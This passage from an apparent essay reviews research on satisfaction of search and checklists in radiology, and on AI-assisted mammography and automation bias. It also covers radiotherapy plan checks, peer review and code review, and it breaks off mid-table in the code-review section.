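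*Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* (De Cassai, Negro and colleagues, 2021), the largest study of the effect of experience, used an online survey to ask anaesthetists how they would manage the anaesthetics of five imaginary patients. The fifth patient's chest radiograph had a gorilla's face hidden in the shadow of the heart. Of the 699 anaesthetists and trainees who answered, 34 (4.9%) reported it. The rate was 7.2% among trainees and 2.7% among those with at least 16 years of experience, but so few people reported the gorilla that the difference could easily be due to chance.

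The 95% miss rate may not apply to anaesthetists who had studied the radiograph. The survey showed the same normal radiograph for each of the first four patients, so anyone who recognised it had little reason to examine it a fifth time. The researchers distributed the survey through Facebook groups and could not tell how long people looked at the image or how seriously they took the task. They had checked that trainees could see the gorilla clearly on a phone, but that only shows that it was visible to people who were paying attention.

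De Cassai and colleagues may also have overcounted misses. Their question was "Any comment on Patient 5?", so anyone who saw the gorilla but took it for a joke or a technical fault could leave the answer blank and be counted as having missed it. They had also asked respondents to point out remarkable findings in each case, which made noticing abnormalities part of the task. The study therefore doesn't meet the conditions that Hults and colleagues set for a clean test of inattentional blindness.

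Experience therefore seems to help in some cases and hurt in others, and the fingerprint experiment gives the clearest hint of when it hurts. Experts learn to ignore variation that is usually harmless, so they are likely to miss a problem that looks like it. For example, an experienced auditor may have learned to ignore small differences in rounding because they rarely matter. If the rounding changes halfway down a column because someone pasted in numbers from the wrong file, a new colleague might be the one who asks about it. These experiments didn't test auditors, but it would be easy to do so by giving the same spreadsheet to experienced and new staff.

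## Checklists for radiologists

In the experiment with the breast tumour, 29 of 30 radiologists found the mass when a tick-list mentioned it, but a hospital would need a list that works when nobody knows what is wrong with the patient. The Iowa researchers tested whether two such lists reduced satisfaction of search. They got the idea from an experiment they had designed for another purpose.

### Speaking the search aloud

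In 2000, Berbaum and colleagues investigated whether readers miss an abnormality because they don't recognise it or because they consider it and reject it. Twenty readers read 58 chest radiographs twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half contained a native abnormality. The readers described aloud what they were attending to and which features looked suspicious, and stated separately what they would report.

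When the researchers left out reports of nodules, the ROC area was unexpectedly no lower for images with a nodule than for the same images without one. Readers who searched similar films silently had repeatedly been less accurate when a nodule was present.

A second analysis did find a loss, though a smaller one. It covered only cases where a reader found the native abnormality in one version of an image and missed it in the other. If the nodule makes no difference, the misses should divide about evenly between the two versions, so a split of 60 misses with the nodule and 40 without would suggest that the nodule caused some of the misses. But this analysis leaves out false alarms, so it can't distinguish a loss of accuracy from a stricter threshold for reporting abnormalities.

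Berbaum and colleagues suggested that describing the search aloud made readers inspect the radiographs more deliberately and systematically. This is plausible, but all 20 readers spoke aloud, so the protection against satisfaction of search is inferred from a comparison with silent readers in earlier experiments. Including silent readers in the same experiment would have made that inference much stronger.

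### The printed checklist

If speaking helped because readers had made up an informal checklist to have something to say, a ready-made checklist might help too. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) tested this with 20 readers in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (SOS means satisfaction of search). The radiographs, 57 this time, came from the spoken-search study, and each reader again saw them with and without an added nodule.

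The checklist was a booklet with a page for each radiograph, where readers had to report on each area of the image, such as the neck, heart, lungs, abdomen and bones. According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, a trade news report on the trial, the list began with the reader's overall impression, and the researchers based the order of the other items on the most common search patterns in the spoken-search study.

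The nodule did not reduce accuracy when readers used the checklist, but these readers were less accurate overall than those who had spoken their search aloud, with an average ROC area of 0.68 against 0.75 (P < .001). Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the advice to use a checklist to counter satisfaction of search was not warranted.

The gap between 0.68 and 0.75 is large in practice. In the simple model from the opening section, these areas correspond to a d′ of about 0.66 and 0.95. If both groups raised false alarms on 20% of normal films, the checklist group would find about 43% of the abnormalities and the group that spoke aloud would find about 54%. These hit rates are only a rough guide because the researchers used a different model.

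The comparison is between two separate studies with different readers. The readers in 2006 may have been weaker, although such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Because the comparison group spoke aloud, the studies can't show that a printed checklist is worse than no checklist. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign readers to use the list, speak freely or read in silence.

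The booklet, rather than the idea of a checklist, may also have been the problem. Readers had to interrupt their search to look at it, and its order differed from the one some of them preferred in the clinic. Berbaum and colleagues suggested that speaking worked better because it fitted each reader's own way of searching, whereas the list imposed a different one.

It is also unclear how much the checklist protected readers from the nodule. If a group finds fewer abnormalities without a nodule, its performance has less room to fall when one is added. The readers could also have become more reluctant to report abnormalities, and the ROC area would not reflect this change in threshold.

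AuntMinnie quotes the researchers as saying that a checklist "fails to prevent the SOS effect", which seems inconsistent with their finding no satisfaction of search (SOS) effect when readers used one. Differences among readers may partly explain this. The half of the 20 readers who said they would consider using a checklist had a lower ROC area than the others (0.64 against 0.71) and a larger SOS effect. The checklist may have harmed the performance of those who relied on it most, but less accurate readers may also be more willing to accept help. Eighteen of the 20 found the checklist tedious and time-consuming.

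### The spoken checklist

Berbaum and colleagues tried again in 2016 with a checklist that radiologists spoke aloud so that they could keep their eyes on the image. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest radiographs with and without an added nodule, and half of the images contained another abnormality. The standard list ran from the neck to the heart, lungs, abdomen and bones. Some of the 11 variants started with the lungs, abdomen or bones, presumably so that radiologists could keep to their usual order.

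The nodule still made the radiologists substantially more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (P < .001). Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the checklist did not reduce this effect, though they thought it useful for organising search and reporting, particularly for students.

The detailed results in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* show the same pattern the group found in 2015 without a checklist. The false alarms in the table exclude false reports of nodules.

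| Measure | Without nodule | With nodule | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, strictest threshold | 25% | 22% | .34 |
| Hits, most lenient threshold | 67% | 57% | .005 |
| False alarms, strictest threshold | 3% | 2% | .63 |
| False alarms, most lenient threshold | 24% | 18% | .02 |

At the most lenient threshold, d′ is about 1.15 without the nodule and 1.09 with it, so the radiologists could tell abnormal from normal images almost as well when the nodule was present. The nodule may still have reduced their accuracy slightly. The researchers estimated the hit rate at a 10% false-alarm rate in four ways, and each estimate was three to five percentage points lower with the nodule, but only one of the differences was statistically significant (P = .03).

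The researchers also recorded when in the search radiologists reported each abnormality. On average, a radiologist reported 21 native abnormalities without the nodule and 17 with it. Of the 21, radiologists reported seven from their first overall impression, ten when the checklist prompted them to examine an area, and four without a prompt. With the nodule, these numbers were six, nine and three, which don't add up to 17 because of rounding.

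The checklist did not protect the radiologists. They overlooked more abnormalities at first glance when there was a nodule, so a protective checklist should have helped them find more in response to prompts. They found slightly fewer, and their false alarms in response to prompts also fell, from 11 to eight (P = .006). Although the checklist directed them to every area in turn, they were still more hesitant to report what they saw there.

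The checklist may have improved their reading in general. At a 10% false-alarm rate, they found about 45% of the abnormalities without the nodule, compared with 33% for the silent readers of 2015. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one from 2006, which had the opposite result. The two studies had different participants, and the comparison is valid only if the images were equally difficult.

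The spoken checklist result does not necessarily contradict the spoken-search study of 2000. Talking appeared to protect readers from a loss of accuracy in that study, but the digital-image readers of 2015 showed no such loss even when silent. The small loss of hits that remained in 2000 may have been a change of threshold like the one in 2016. If so, speaking may help readers recognise abnormalities without making them more willing to report them.

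Adamo and colleagues write in their review that checklists "did affect" these errors. They almost certainly meant "did not", because they contrast the Iowa trials with a case in which a checklist helped, then say that the possibility of several targets in one image may limit what checklists can do. The 2016 trial supports this reading. The 2006 trial is harder to summarise because the effect was absent but overall accuracy was poor.

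### Students and trainees

Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, expected a checklist to help students more than experienced radiologists, because students don't already have a routine that it can disrupt. The researchers randomly assigned 40 medical students in Maastricht to read 18 radiographs with or without a checklist. All the students first heard the same 15-minute lecture, which covered every type of abnormality in the test.

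The checklist listed areas of the chest along with potential pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses. For example, it included deformities and fractures for the ribs and spine, and nipple shadows, which can be misleading, for the soft tissues. This made it much more informative than the Iowa lists, which as described mainly named areas to examine.

Students who used the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities in images that contained several, compared with 41.9% for those without it (P = .04). These 13 images contained 37 abnormalities, so students with the checklist found about three more each. On the three images with a single abnormality, students with the checklist found 27.5% and those without it found 25.0%. On the two normal images, students with the checklist correctly reported nothing abnormal 37.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for those without it. Neither of these last two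 differences was significant.

The experiment by Kok's group can't show whether the checklist reduced satisfaction of search or improved detection in general. A list that reminds students to check for fluid around the lungs will help them find it whether or not there is also a broken rib. A benefit appeared only on images with more than one abnormality, but the three images with one abnormality were too few to show whether the checklist helped there too. The group also had no copies of the images with one abnormality removed, which it needed to tell the two explanations apart.

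The students may also have reported more findings overall, whether correct or not. Kok and colleagues awarded points for correct findings and did not report false alarms on the 16 abnormal images. There was no sign of more false alarms with the checklist on the normal images, but there were only two of these, too few to tell. The researchers also did not record whether students used the checklist during the search or only to check their answers afterwards.

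Students had an hour for the whole test, or more than three minutes per image, about four times as long as a typical reading in the Iowa film experiments. Many still found the checklist time-consuming. Seven of the 20 who used it thought it was incomplete, and some of them worried that a gap could mislead the reader. Kok and colleagues suggest, for example, that a list that mentions rib fractures might lead a student to forget other diseases of the ribs or fractures of other bones.

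Hospitals often build checklists into structured reports, in which a radiologist fills in a template with a heading for each area. *Structured Reports and Radiology Residents* (2020) argues that these templates help trainees search in an organised way and mention important negative findings, but may keep them from developing their own search pattern. Radiology Business, a trade publication, describes a study at the Mayo Clinic in which revisions to residents' reports on CT scans of head and neck arteries fell by 50% when the residents used a template. However, a senior doctor may revise a report because it is unclear or incomplete, so fewer revisions don't necessarily mean fewer missed abnormalities.

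Two residency programmes added a checklist to the software that residents used to dictate reports on CT scans of the face. Residents used it in 85% of reports at the programme that required it and 9% at the programme that suggested it. The share of reports that senior radiologists corrected did not change significantly in the first few months. At the programme that required the checklist, the number of particular missed findings rose from about 13 to about 20 per 100 reports. The residents had no special training in using the checklist, and because the study compared reports from before and after its introduction, other changes over the same period could have affected the results.

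### Loosely defined targets

Adamo and colleagues contrast the Iowa trials with a 2020 laboratory search experiment in which a checklist did help. Lay people did a task that Wolfe's group had designed to mimic the search for incidental findings. Each person memorised three specific pictures, such as a particular mug, and the names of three categories, such as animals or furniture, then looked for any of these in displays of up to 12 objects. The specific pictures stood for the disease a radiologist suspects, and the categories for the other findings she should report.

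People missed many more of the category targets than of the specific pictures, although they knew both counted. The researchers tried several remedies on separate groups. One group saw an extra display every ten trials with one object marked, often an example of a category target. Another group answered two questions about every display, one about the specific pictures and one about the categories. A third group had a checklist of all six targets next to the display and had to answer yes or no for each before moving on.

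| Remedy | People | Category targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reminders, three pictures and three categories | 12 | 30% |
| Regular reminders, one picture and one category | 12 | 26% |
| Separate question about the categories | 12 | 35% |
| Yes or no for each target | 11 | 18% |

Only the checklist clearly reduced misses. The reminders didn't help even when searchers had just one category to remember, so forgetting the categories probably wasn't the cause. Searchers also recognised 98% of category targets when a red box marked the object. The separate question failed because people spent only about a second on it, after doing most of their searching for the first question.

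The groups in this comparison were small, and the checklist displays contained a target more often than the others (70% against 50%). In Wolfe's earlier experiments, people missed fewer category targets when these were more common, so the higher frequency may explain some of the improvement. People also took longer with the checklist, about 8.5 seconds per display compared with about three when they answered two questions.

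Unlike the other experiments, the checklist experiment included displays with more than one target. People missed 1.3% of specific pictures when there was one in the display but 4.5% when there were two (P < .001). This looks like satisfaction of search, even though people had to give a separate answer for each picture. Finding a specific picture made no difference to the category targets, which people missed 18.5% of the time when they were alone and 18.1% when there was also a specific picture. The checklist reduced the misses that came from vague targets but did not eliminate the second-target effect.

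### When a list helps

A checklist can help people look for a category of abnormality they would not otherwise have considered. This is probably how the tick-list helped with the breast tumour, because the radiologists who had to click on nodules had no reason to think about breasts. Students are in a similar position with many abnormalities, even ones they have heard about in a lecture. A list adds these to the student's search template, or at least makes the student spend some time on them.

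A radiologist reading an ordinary chest film is less likely to need a checklist, since she already knows to examine the bones. Researchers who added a checklist to residents' structured reports found no significant reduction in missed fractures. They had expected this, because residents look for fractures anyway.

On plain films, readers have usually looked at the abnormality they miss. In Samuel's eye-tracking experiment, a checklist that only made radiologists look everywhere could have prevented at most about one in ten misses. Preventing the others would require helping readers recognise what they are looking at, which the word "bones" in a checklist booklet doesn't do.

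A checklist also does little to reduce reluctance to report. A radiologist who has found a nodule can complete every item on her checklist and still leave out a faint shadow in the abdomen that might be a gallstone, because she saw it and decided it wasn't worth mentioning.

A checklist might work better if it made the radiologist rate the most suspicious spot in each area, even when she thinks it is probably nothing. In the Iowa experiments, readers rated their confidence only in findings they chose to mention, so they could leave out a doubtful shadow. Required ratings would produce many more doubtful findings to check, and the Iowa checklist trials didn't test this approach.

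The experiment with pictures and categories also suggests that a checklist helps more by requiring an answer about each item than by just mentioning it. People already knew the categories by heart, and further reminders did not help, but they improved when they had to answer a separate question about each category. Six questions about 12 objects are manageable, but a scan of the abdomen could contain so many kinds of incidental findings that radiologists would not accept a form that asked about all of them.

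Rereading images with a checklist may also do harm. *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation when using artificial intelligence* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) reports a small test in which 14 radiographers read five bone examinations with AI feedback, then reread them with the feedback and a checklist. Three made fewer correct diagnoses the second time and none made more, but the overall difference was not significant. The test had only five examinations and no group that reread them without a checklist, so it can't show whether the checklist or the second reading caused the drop.

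The evidence on checklists is still thin. In *Checklists for interpreting chest radiographs* (2023), Sethole, Mshunqane and Kekana set out a plan for what they believed would be the first literature review on the subject. They want to develop a checklist for South African hospitals that have X-ray equipment but no radiologist on site, where other doctors have to interpret the images. These doctors probably have more in common with the students in Maastricht than with the radiologists in the Iowa trials, so the Iowa results are not a strong reason to expect the checklist to fail.

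The Iowa checklist trials also used only single radiographs. In chest CT, readers more often fail to look at a lesion at all, so a checklist could prevent more misses there if it sent them back to the slices they had skimmed. Researchers could test this by adding a checklist to the Iowa CT experiment and measuring how many abnormalities radiologists report and how long they spend on the slices without the nodule.

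## Reviewing after software has marked or made the work

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks spots on an image as suspicious, whereas a checklist reminds a radiologist which parts to examine. A radiologist who doesn't have to hunt for the marked abnormality might have more attention left for other abnormalities, but the mark might also draw her attention away from the rest of the image.

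Older ways of highlighting part of an image suggest the second outcome is possible. Doctors sometimes inject a dye that makes certain areas stand out on an X-ray. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment by Edmund Franken and others in which radiologists missed more second abnormalities on such images than on plain films. Franken's team speculated that the bright areas drew attention away from the dimmer ones.

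### Marks on a lung nodule

To test whether CAD reduces satisfaction of search, the Iowa group simulated software that never made a mistake. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) had 16 observers read 57 chest radiographs with and without an added nodule. Half of the images contained a native abnormality. A mark pointed to every nodule.

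With marks, observers reported more nodules than readers had in an earlier experiment without them (49 against 43, P < .01). But the nodule still made them less accurate on the native abnormalities, lowering the ROC area from 0.68 to 0.65. In the simple model from the opening section, this corresponds to finding about 38% of abnormalities instead of 43% at a 20% false-alarm rate. The loss of accuracy was about as large as in the earlier experiment (P = .52).

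The evidence for a loss in this experiment is modest. The P value was below .05 on a one-tailed test for a drop in accuracy, and a test for a change in either direction would have doubled it. Decision thresholds were also somewhat stricter than in the earlier studies (P = .052). Berbaum's group took this as a possible sign that observers searched less for native abnormalities, but the earlier studies used different groups of readers.

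Adamo and colleagues cite a later Iowa experiment as an exception to this result. In *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013), 15 residents and fellows read 51 chest CTs, 24 of which contained subtle nodules. This time the nodules were the test targets, and the researchers compared how well readers found them with and without other abnormalities present. The readers then returned for a session in which simulated CAD marked the nodules.

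The marks made readers much more accurate at finding nodules, and no worse at finding the other abnormalities. But this doesn't show that CAD reduces satisfaction of search, because without CAD, the other abnormalities had not made readers less accurate at finding nodules. Schartz and colleagues suggest that readers were so poor at finding the nodules in any scan that their accuracy could hardly drop further. Readers had also seen the scans before the CAD session, which may have helped them.

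The two experiments are therefore consistent. In both, marking the nodule helped readers find it, but neither showed that the marks helped them find anything else. Schartz and colleagues also found that readers detected nodules much better in a session where no scan contained another kind of abnormality. Having to look for every kind of abnormality may have made nodules harder to find, even in scans with no other abnormality.

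### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used commercial AI software for mammograms to test how readers behave when software misses something. Simulated CAD that always marks the nodule can't show this. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with it, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

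The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 of them, and in another 14 it had marked a suspicious spot in a healthy woman. It was right in the other 32, where it had marked the cancer in 26 women and nothing in six healthy women.

For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median hit rate fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. With AI, readers also moved their eyes slightly less often, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. Taib's team interprets this as reduced search effort, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026).

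In the 14 cases where the software had marked a harmless spot, the median false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%, whereas it should have risen if readers had simply followed the software. This is a drop of about 0.5 on the scale used for d′, and the hit rate for the unmarked cancers fell by about 0.8 on the same scale. Readers may therefore have been more reluctant to report anything in the second round, which could account for a good part of the missed cancers.

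The software's scores may also have reassured readers. It scored spots from 0 to 100 and displayed marks on those scoring at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A low score may have helped readers dismiss a spot that had worried them. They could have taken the absence of any mark as an even stronger sign of no cancer.

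All readers used AI in the second round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of rereading the same mammograms. It had only ten readers, who had little experience with AI. Forty of the 60 mammograms contained cancer, and the software had missed 35% of these, so the results don't show how often AI leads readers to miss cancers in ordinary screening.

Jesse Gommers and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that they were more accurate with it. With AI, they looked at the lesions for longer (5.4 seconds against 4.4) but at less of the breast (9.5% of its area against 11.1%), according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Total reading time hardly changed, but as in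 the Iowa CT experiment, more of it went to the abnormality. This helps if the software marks the right places, but a cancer elsewhere in the breast gets less attention.

### More accurate on average

AI can make readers more accurate overall and still make them miss more cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) reports a test with 758 mammography examinations, half of them from women with cancer.

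| Radiologists' readings | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 318 of 379 (84%) | 295 of 379 (78%) |
| Healthy women flagged | 126 of 379 (33%) | 57 of 379 (15%) |
| d′ | about 1.4 | about 1.8 |

With AI, the radiologists were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but they also needed to be surer before flagging anything. They raised 69 fewer false alarms and missed 23 more cancers. In screening, where very few women have cancer, this could be a reasonable trade-off.

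Whether readers find more cancers with AI depends on how many the software marks. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85% of the cancers that the software would mark and 71% of those it would miss. With the software, she finds 95% of the marked cancers and, as in Taib's experiment, 39% of the unmarked ones. She gains 10 percentage points on marked cancers and loses 32 on unmarked ones, so she finds more cancers overall only if the software marks more than about 76% of them.

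Large trials are a better guide to the overall effect. *AI ziet gemiste borstkanker, maar klinische winst onzeker*, in the Dutch trade publication ICT&health, describes a randomised trial from 2026 with more than 105,000 women. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The trial measured only the net effect, so the AI group could still have missed some unmarked cancers that two radiologists would have found without AI.

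Software that marks more kinds of abnormality leaves fewer of them unmarked. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (2024), 24 physicians read chest X-rays with and without an AI system that covered many categories. With the system, they missed 14.4% of abnormalities instead of 24.3% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. These too are averages, and they don't show whether the physicians became worse at finding the abnormalities that the system missed.

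Neither Taib's experiment nor these averages isolate satisfaction of search, because a reader who misses a cancer on a mammogram with no marks may have missed it because they trusted the software. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) gives an invented example of satisfaction of search with AI. A radiologist and her AI software agree on a tumour in the left breast, so she stops searching and misses suspicious specks of calcium in the right. The agreement gives her another reason to feel she has finished searching, but the example only illustrates the argument and isn't evidence for it. Researchers could test this with mammograms that contain two cancers, comparing how often readers find the second when the software marks only the first and when it marks neither.

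### Software that checks after the radiologist

If marks distract the reader, software can show them only after she has finished her report. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested this on 25,104 chest radiographs from two Dutch hospitals. Software compared each image with the radiologist's finished report and flagged possible abnormalities that the report didn't mention.

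The software flagged 5,289 radiographs. A radiologist employed by the software's manufacturer reviewed them in less than five hours, at about three seconds each, and judged that 47 contained a relevant missed finding. The hospitals' radiologists agreed on 35 of these. Twenty-five were lung nodules, and the rest were collapsed lungs or areas of dense lung tissue. The software flagged about 150 radiographs for every confirmed miss.

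The confirmed misses made up 0.1% of all radiographs, but the true rate was probably higher. The software could flag only a few kinds of abnormality, and a reviewer who spends three seconds on an image may dismiss a real one. Two earlier studies that Topff and colleagues cite found relevant misses in 2.4% and 11.3% of selected radiographs that radiologists had reported as normal.

This order keeps the marks from influencing the first reading, because the reader doesn't see them until she has signed her report. It doesn't prevent satisfaction of search during that reading, but it can catch some of the resulting misses if the software can detect the second type of abnormality. A programmer could do the same by reading a colleague's code before opening the AI comments on it.

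### A checklist for reading bones with AI

Another possible remedy is to show the marks from the start and give readers a checklist that encourages them to look beyond the marks. McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in the small bone-reading experiment from the last section. The 14 participants were radiographers, who take X-rays and in Britain often give a first opinion on them. They had AI feedback both times and the checklist only the second time.

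The checklist covered general considerations, normal variations that can look like disease, soft tissues, bones and joints, and the AI feedback itself. It was meant to make radiographers search the whole image and consider things that the AI could not. The AI feedback was a heat map of the areas that most influenced the software. For each examination, participants typed a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

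Accuracy did not improve with the checklist. Participants gave the right diagnosis in 51 of 70 readings before they had it and 47 of 70 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = .57). Confidence rose for six people and fell for six. The researchers used a statistical test for separate groups although the same people had read the images twice, but a paired test would not have changed the conclusion. Only three people's scores changed, and by chance all three would move in the same direction one time in four.

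The test could not show whether the checklist protects against the software's mistakes, because the researchers used only examinations that the software had diagnosed correctly. It was right about only 57% of the clinical images in the collection. The radiographers' problem was closer to too little trust in the software than too much. None of them got all five right in either round, so they sometimes rejected correct feedback, and 11 of the 14 said that the AI had not influenced them.

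Two of the five examinations contained an abnormality. McLaughlin and colleagues didn't plant second abnormalities, so their experiment tests neither the main remedy for automation bias nor satisfaction of search.

### Treatment plans made by software

A reviewer can still form her own opinion of a mammogram that software has marked. When software has made the whole plan or report, she has to judge many decisions that she didn't make.

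Radiotherapy is an early example. Before a patient receives radiation, someone outlines the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan and works out how to direct the beams. A medical physicist then checks the plan. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which this check catches about two-thirds of errors, while all the hospital's checks together catch 97%. Nealon's team worked with the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that draws the outlines and produces the plan automatically.

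They gave eight experienced physicists ten of these plans to check in their usual way. Five plans contained a deliberate error, one in each:

- treatment of the wrong side of the body
- a failure to identify the isocentre, the point around which the treatment machine turns
- a dose that did not properly cover the target
- a wrongly scaled dose, too high or too low overall (an error of normalisation)
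- a misplaced reference point.

After a two-week break, the physicists checked ten new plans with a similar mix of errors, this time using a 90-item checklist. They found 27 of 40 errors without the checklist and 35 of 40 with it (P = .02). Detection of the scaling error rose from 25% to 75%, and detection of the coverage error from 50% to 100%. If each type of error appeared once in each round, these percentages account for the whole improvement:

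| Error | Found without checklist | Found with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly scaled dose | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Poor coverage of the target | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| The other three errors combined | 21 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| All errors | 27 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Physicists already found most of the other three without the checklist, so it had little to add. Nealon and colleagues note that the isocentre and reference-point errors were the easiest to find in both of their studies, even though they are somewhat specific to this software. They attribute this to the clear report that comes with each plan. Software that shows its choices clearly may help a reviewer as much as a checklist does.

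The improvement may have had other causes. All eight physicists used the checklist in the second round, when they had more practice with this kind of plan. The plans in that round were also new, and some of their errors may have been easier to see. Nealon and colleagues report the errors found but not how often the physicists raised false alarms about the five sound plans, so the checklist may have made them quicker to object to any plan.

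The checklist was also well matched to the test, because the team used the same analysis of how the software could fail both to write the checklist and to choose the errors. This approach is sensible for a hospital that knows its software's weaknesses, but the result is little evidence of whether the checklist would help with errors that nobody predicted. The tick-list that mentioned a breast mass was similarly well matched to its test.

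Most of the physicists thought the list was too long and that it repeated their normal checks. The team cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 medical physics residents, randomly assigned to use it or not. Those without the list found 21 of 40 errors (53%) and those with it found 21 of 30 (70%), but the difference was not significant (P = .08). The groups were uneven because some residents in the checklist group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The paper also gives the wrong average for the eight residents without the list, 2.9 errors each, although 21 errors would make it 2.6.

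A reminder to check target coverage helps only reviewers who can recognise when the coverage is wrong, which limits what a checklist can do. With a checklist, all eight physicists found the error in target coverage, but only one of the six residents did. None of the eight residents without a checklist found it. Nealon and colleagues suggest that residents lack the experience to see where the target should be when it includes lymph nodes.

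No plan in either study contained more than one error, so the results can't show whether finding one error makes a physicist miss another. Researchers could test this by planting the coverage error in two copies of a plan and adding a wrong-side error to one. Experienced physicists found the coverage error about half the time without a checklist, so the rate would have room to fall. The scaling error would be a poor choice because so few found it to begin with.

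Even if physicists did miss more second errors, the harm would depend on how the hospital fixed the rejected plan. If it made a new plan from scratch and checked it in full, the second error might disappear or the next reviewer might catch it. But if someone corrected only the wrong side and sent the plan on, the poor coverage would remain.

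## Reviewers of manuscripts and program code

Reviewers of a manuscript, like those of a treatment plan, can send it back for correction without noticing a second error. But reviewing a manuscript takes much longer than reading an X-ray. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found that reviewers in a trial at the British Medical Journal (BMJ) took an average of 109 minutes per manuscript without training and 117 minutes with it, roughly 150 times the 46 seconds that readers in Iowa typically spent on a chest film.

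Reviewers also read a document in order, and many errors can be found only by comparing passages. A total is wrong only if it does not match the figures above it, and a line of program code may be wrong only because the documentation describes different behavior. The reviewer has to remember one passage while she reads another, so a first flaw that occupied her memory could interfere with her search more than it would on a single image.

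### Errors planted in manuscripts

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported how many errors journal reviewers find in papers whose errors the researchers already know. They randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. Each reviewer assessed up to three papers, one of them before the training. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on the failings of peer review, the papers were articles accepted for publication, and the researchers had put nine major and five minor errors into each. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper.

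Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. In all three, they most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments, which can invalidate the whole comparison. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

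Reviewers who recommended rejection also listed more errors overall. If finding a fatal flaw made reviewers stop looking, we would expect the opposite. However, this doesn't show that the fatal flaw caused no missed errors, because careful reviewers probably find more errors and so have more reasons to reject. Suppose careful reviewers would list five errors in a paper with sound randomisation but only four when the randomisation is biased, while hasty reviewers list two in either case. If the careful ones reject the paper with biased randomisation and the hasty ones don't, the rejecters will list twice as many errors, even though each of them lists one fewer than they would have without the fatal flaw.

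A reviewer may also leave out an error that she noticed. Once she has explained that the randomisation is biased, she may see little point in adding that the abstract overstates the result, since the editor already has sufficient reason to reject the paper. In the terms used for radiologists, her decision threshold has become stricter. The omission does no harm if the paper is never published, but the authors may fix the randomisation section, send the paper to another journal and leave the abstract as it was.

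Reviewers who recommend publication may instead leave out an error because they consider it too small to stand in the way of a paper they like. For either group, you can't tell from a list of reported errors whether a reviewer missed an error or noticed it and left it out.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could first restore the sound randomisation in half of the copies and compare how many of the other eight major errors reviewers report in each version. If reviewers reported fewer in the version with biased randomisation, the researchers could then ask them about the passages containing the unreported errors, so that reviewers who had noticed an error but left it out could say so.

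Training had a modest effect. According to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, both trained groups identified significantly more major errors than the untrained group soon after the training, but the advantage disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. This was reasonable because all three papers contained serious errors, but the trial can't show whether trained reviewers would also have been harsher on a sound paper.

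Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and came to a similar conclusion. Training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely the published papers reported their methods and results. As with the radiologists' checklists, reminders that don't require an answer seem to achieve little.

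### A colleague's comment about the first bug

Before a software team adds a change to its program, one or more of the programmer's colleagues read the new code and comment on it. Later reviewers can usually see the earlier comments, so they may know about one bug before they start looking for others.

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether seeing an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug makes reviewers miss others. This experiment comes closest to testing satisfaction of search in text. Eighty-five developers each reviewed one of two Java code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same type and one of a different type. The researchers randomly assigned 43 developers to see a comment from an earlier reviewer pointing out one of the two similar bugs. The other 42 saw no comment.

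In the first change, the comment was about a null value, a variable with nothing in it, which may crash a program that tries to use it. This null value could come from another part of the program, and programmers often assume that the other part has already checked for it. The other type of bug was a corner case, an unusual input for which the code gives the wrong answer. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, and the other type of bug was a null value of the kind that reviewers normally look for.

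| Comment was about | Bug still to be found | Found with comment | Found without comment | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null value | Another null value | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | below .001 |
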